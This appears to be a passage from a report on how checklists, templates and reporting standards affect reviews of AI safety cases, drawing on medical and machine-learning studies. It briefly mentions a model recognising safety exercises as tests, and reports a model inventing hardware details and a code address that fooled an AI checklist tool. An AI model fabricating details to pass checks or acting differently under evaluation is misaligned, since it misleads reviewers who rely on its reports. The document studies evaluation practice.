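Suppose ten reviewers score how well the break-in case supports its claim. Nine give it 8 out of 10. The tenth notices that the model recognised the exercises as tests, and gives it 2. The average is 7.4, and the expected squared error of a reviewer chosen at random, measured from that average, is about 3.2. If a checklist led all ten to notice the problem and give the case a 2, they would agree perfectly, but their bias from the original average would be 5.4 points and their squared error about 29. By this measure, the checklist is nine times worse than no checklist, even though it exposed the gap. Researchers would do better to test a safety checklist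 on documents with planted faults and count how many more faults reviewers find when they use it.

### Templates and reporting standards

Recurring criticisms can also help authors before a review begins. They can become a template, which gives the author a structure to fill in, or a reporting standard, which lists the facts a document should contain.

Lee and colleagues based their templates for AI safety cases partly on weaknesses they found in 112 earlier studies. Some claims had no stated conditions, some arguments compared a system with an existing one without saying how much worse would be unacceptable, and some evidence came with no standard for judging its quality. They turned these weaknesses into requirements. In the break-in case, the author would have to say which model version and tools the claim covers, and what change would make the evidence out of date. Lee and colleagues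 tried the approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate contract bids. This trial shows that someone can fill in the template, but not that the resulting safety case has fewer gaps than one written without it.

Reed and colleagues used a reporting standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts and included a three-page form for developers in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The standard covers how well a developer reports its tests, not the quality of the tests themselves.

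Even so, a reporting question can change what readers conclude. DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. OpenAI's report showed o3 and the older o1 both scoring 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct option. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version that required models to pick out every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a dangerous ability that the easier version had hidden. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's advice to use the harder version, which came out after OpenAI's report, but if a standard question had covered the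 test's format, readers would have known to be careful with the result.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so they cannot show whether the standard improves reporting. The best evidence on that comes from medical journals, where researchers have run randomised trials of similar checklists.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tried the simplest approach in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Journals emailed some reviewers, asking them to check for ten important items that authors often report badly. In 243 published reports of clinical trials, authors adequately reported 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. In 178 published plans for trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

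Asking authors to fill in a checklist made little difference in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, which covered 1,689 manuscripts about animal research. No paper in either group met the full guidelines. Compliance improved on only one item, the description of how researchers housed and cared for the animals, where it rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

A more demanding approach worked. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a specialist check eight items in each manuscript and send the authors a specific request for whatever was missing. The revised papers adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, compared with 5.7 after ordinary review. The trial included only 24 manuscripts, and the specialist spent nearly an hour and a half on each. A company deciding whether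 to release a frontier model could easily spare that time, although it is a lot for a journal.

These trials measured whether papers included the information, not whether the research was sound. Some journal editors worry that reviewers who spend their time checking for missing items will have less to say about more important matters. The same could happen in a safety review, which is another reason for reviewers to write down their own doubts first.

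### Writing to the checklist

Once authors know the questions, they can supply answers that satisfy the list without improving the work. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that the checklist NeurIPS introduced in 2019 grew out of "recurrent gaps in experimental methodology". Only 34% of reviewers said the authors' answers helped them evaluate a paper. Authors said they had made their code available for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for 27.7% of all submissions.

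*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyses 10,405 checklists from conferences on language technology. Authors seemed to report eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced, but part of the rise may be because the earlier figures come from a hand check of 50 papers and the later ones from authors' own answers. Reporting hardly changed over the following year. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this pattern predicts. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors simply ticked every box.

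*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, built from OpenAI's GPT-4, that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. Most authors who answered a survey found it useful, and 35 described specific changes they planned to make. The researchers then had another model rewrite the authors' explanations for their answers, without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a description of computer hardware and a web address for the code, and the tool accepted both. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a developer could also use a newer model to write the answers.

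For a safety case, the danger is greatest when a question is only about whether the document mentions something. A developer who had looked at just two of the 40 exercises could truthfully answer "yes" to "Does the case report a check of the scoring?" The question "How many of the 40 results did someone outside the team rescore, and how many changed?" is harder to satisfy with a poor check.

Changing the questions from time to time should also help, because developers cannot prepare for all of them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough example. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, and the average score rose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and added companies, and the average fell from 58 to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's own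 score fell from 60 to 31, which the added companies cannot explain. But Meta may have disclosed less, or the new questions may have been harder, so the drop does not prove that companies had prepared for the old list.

Developers can also choose which tests to report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether the developer ran a test on earlier versions of the model and left out the results, and another about technical ways to make such answers checkable. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its private test plan before testing begins. A reviewer who later sees the plan could confirm that it matches the fingerprint and ask about any planned test missing from the safety case. The fingerprint would not reveal tests that the developer ran but never put in the plan.
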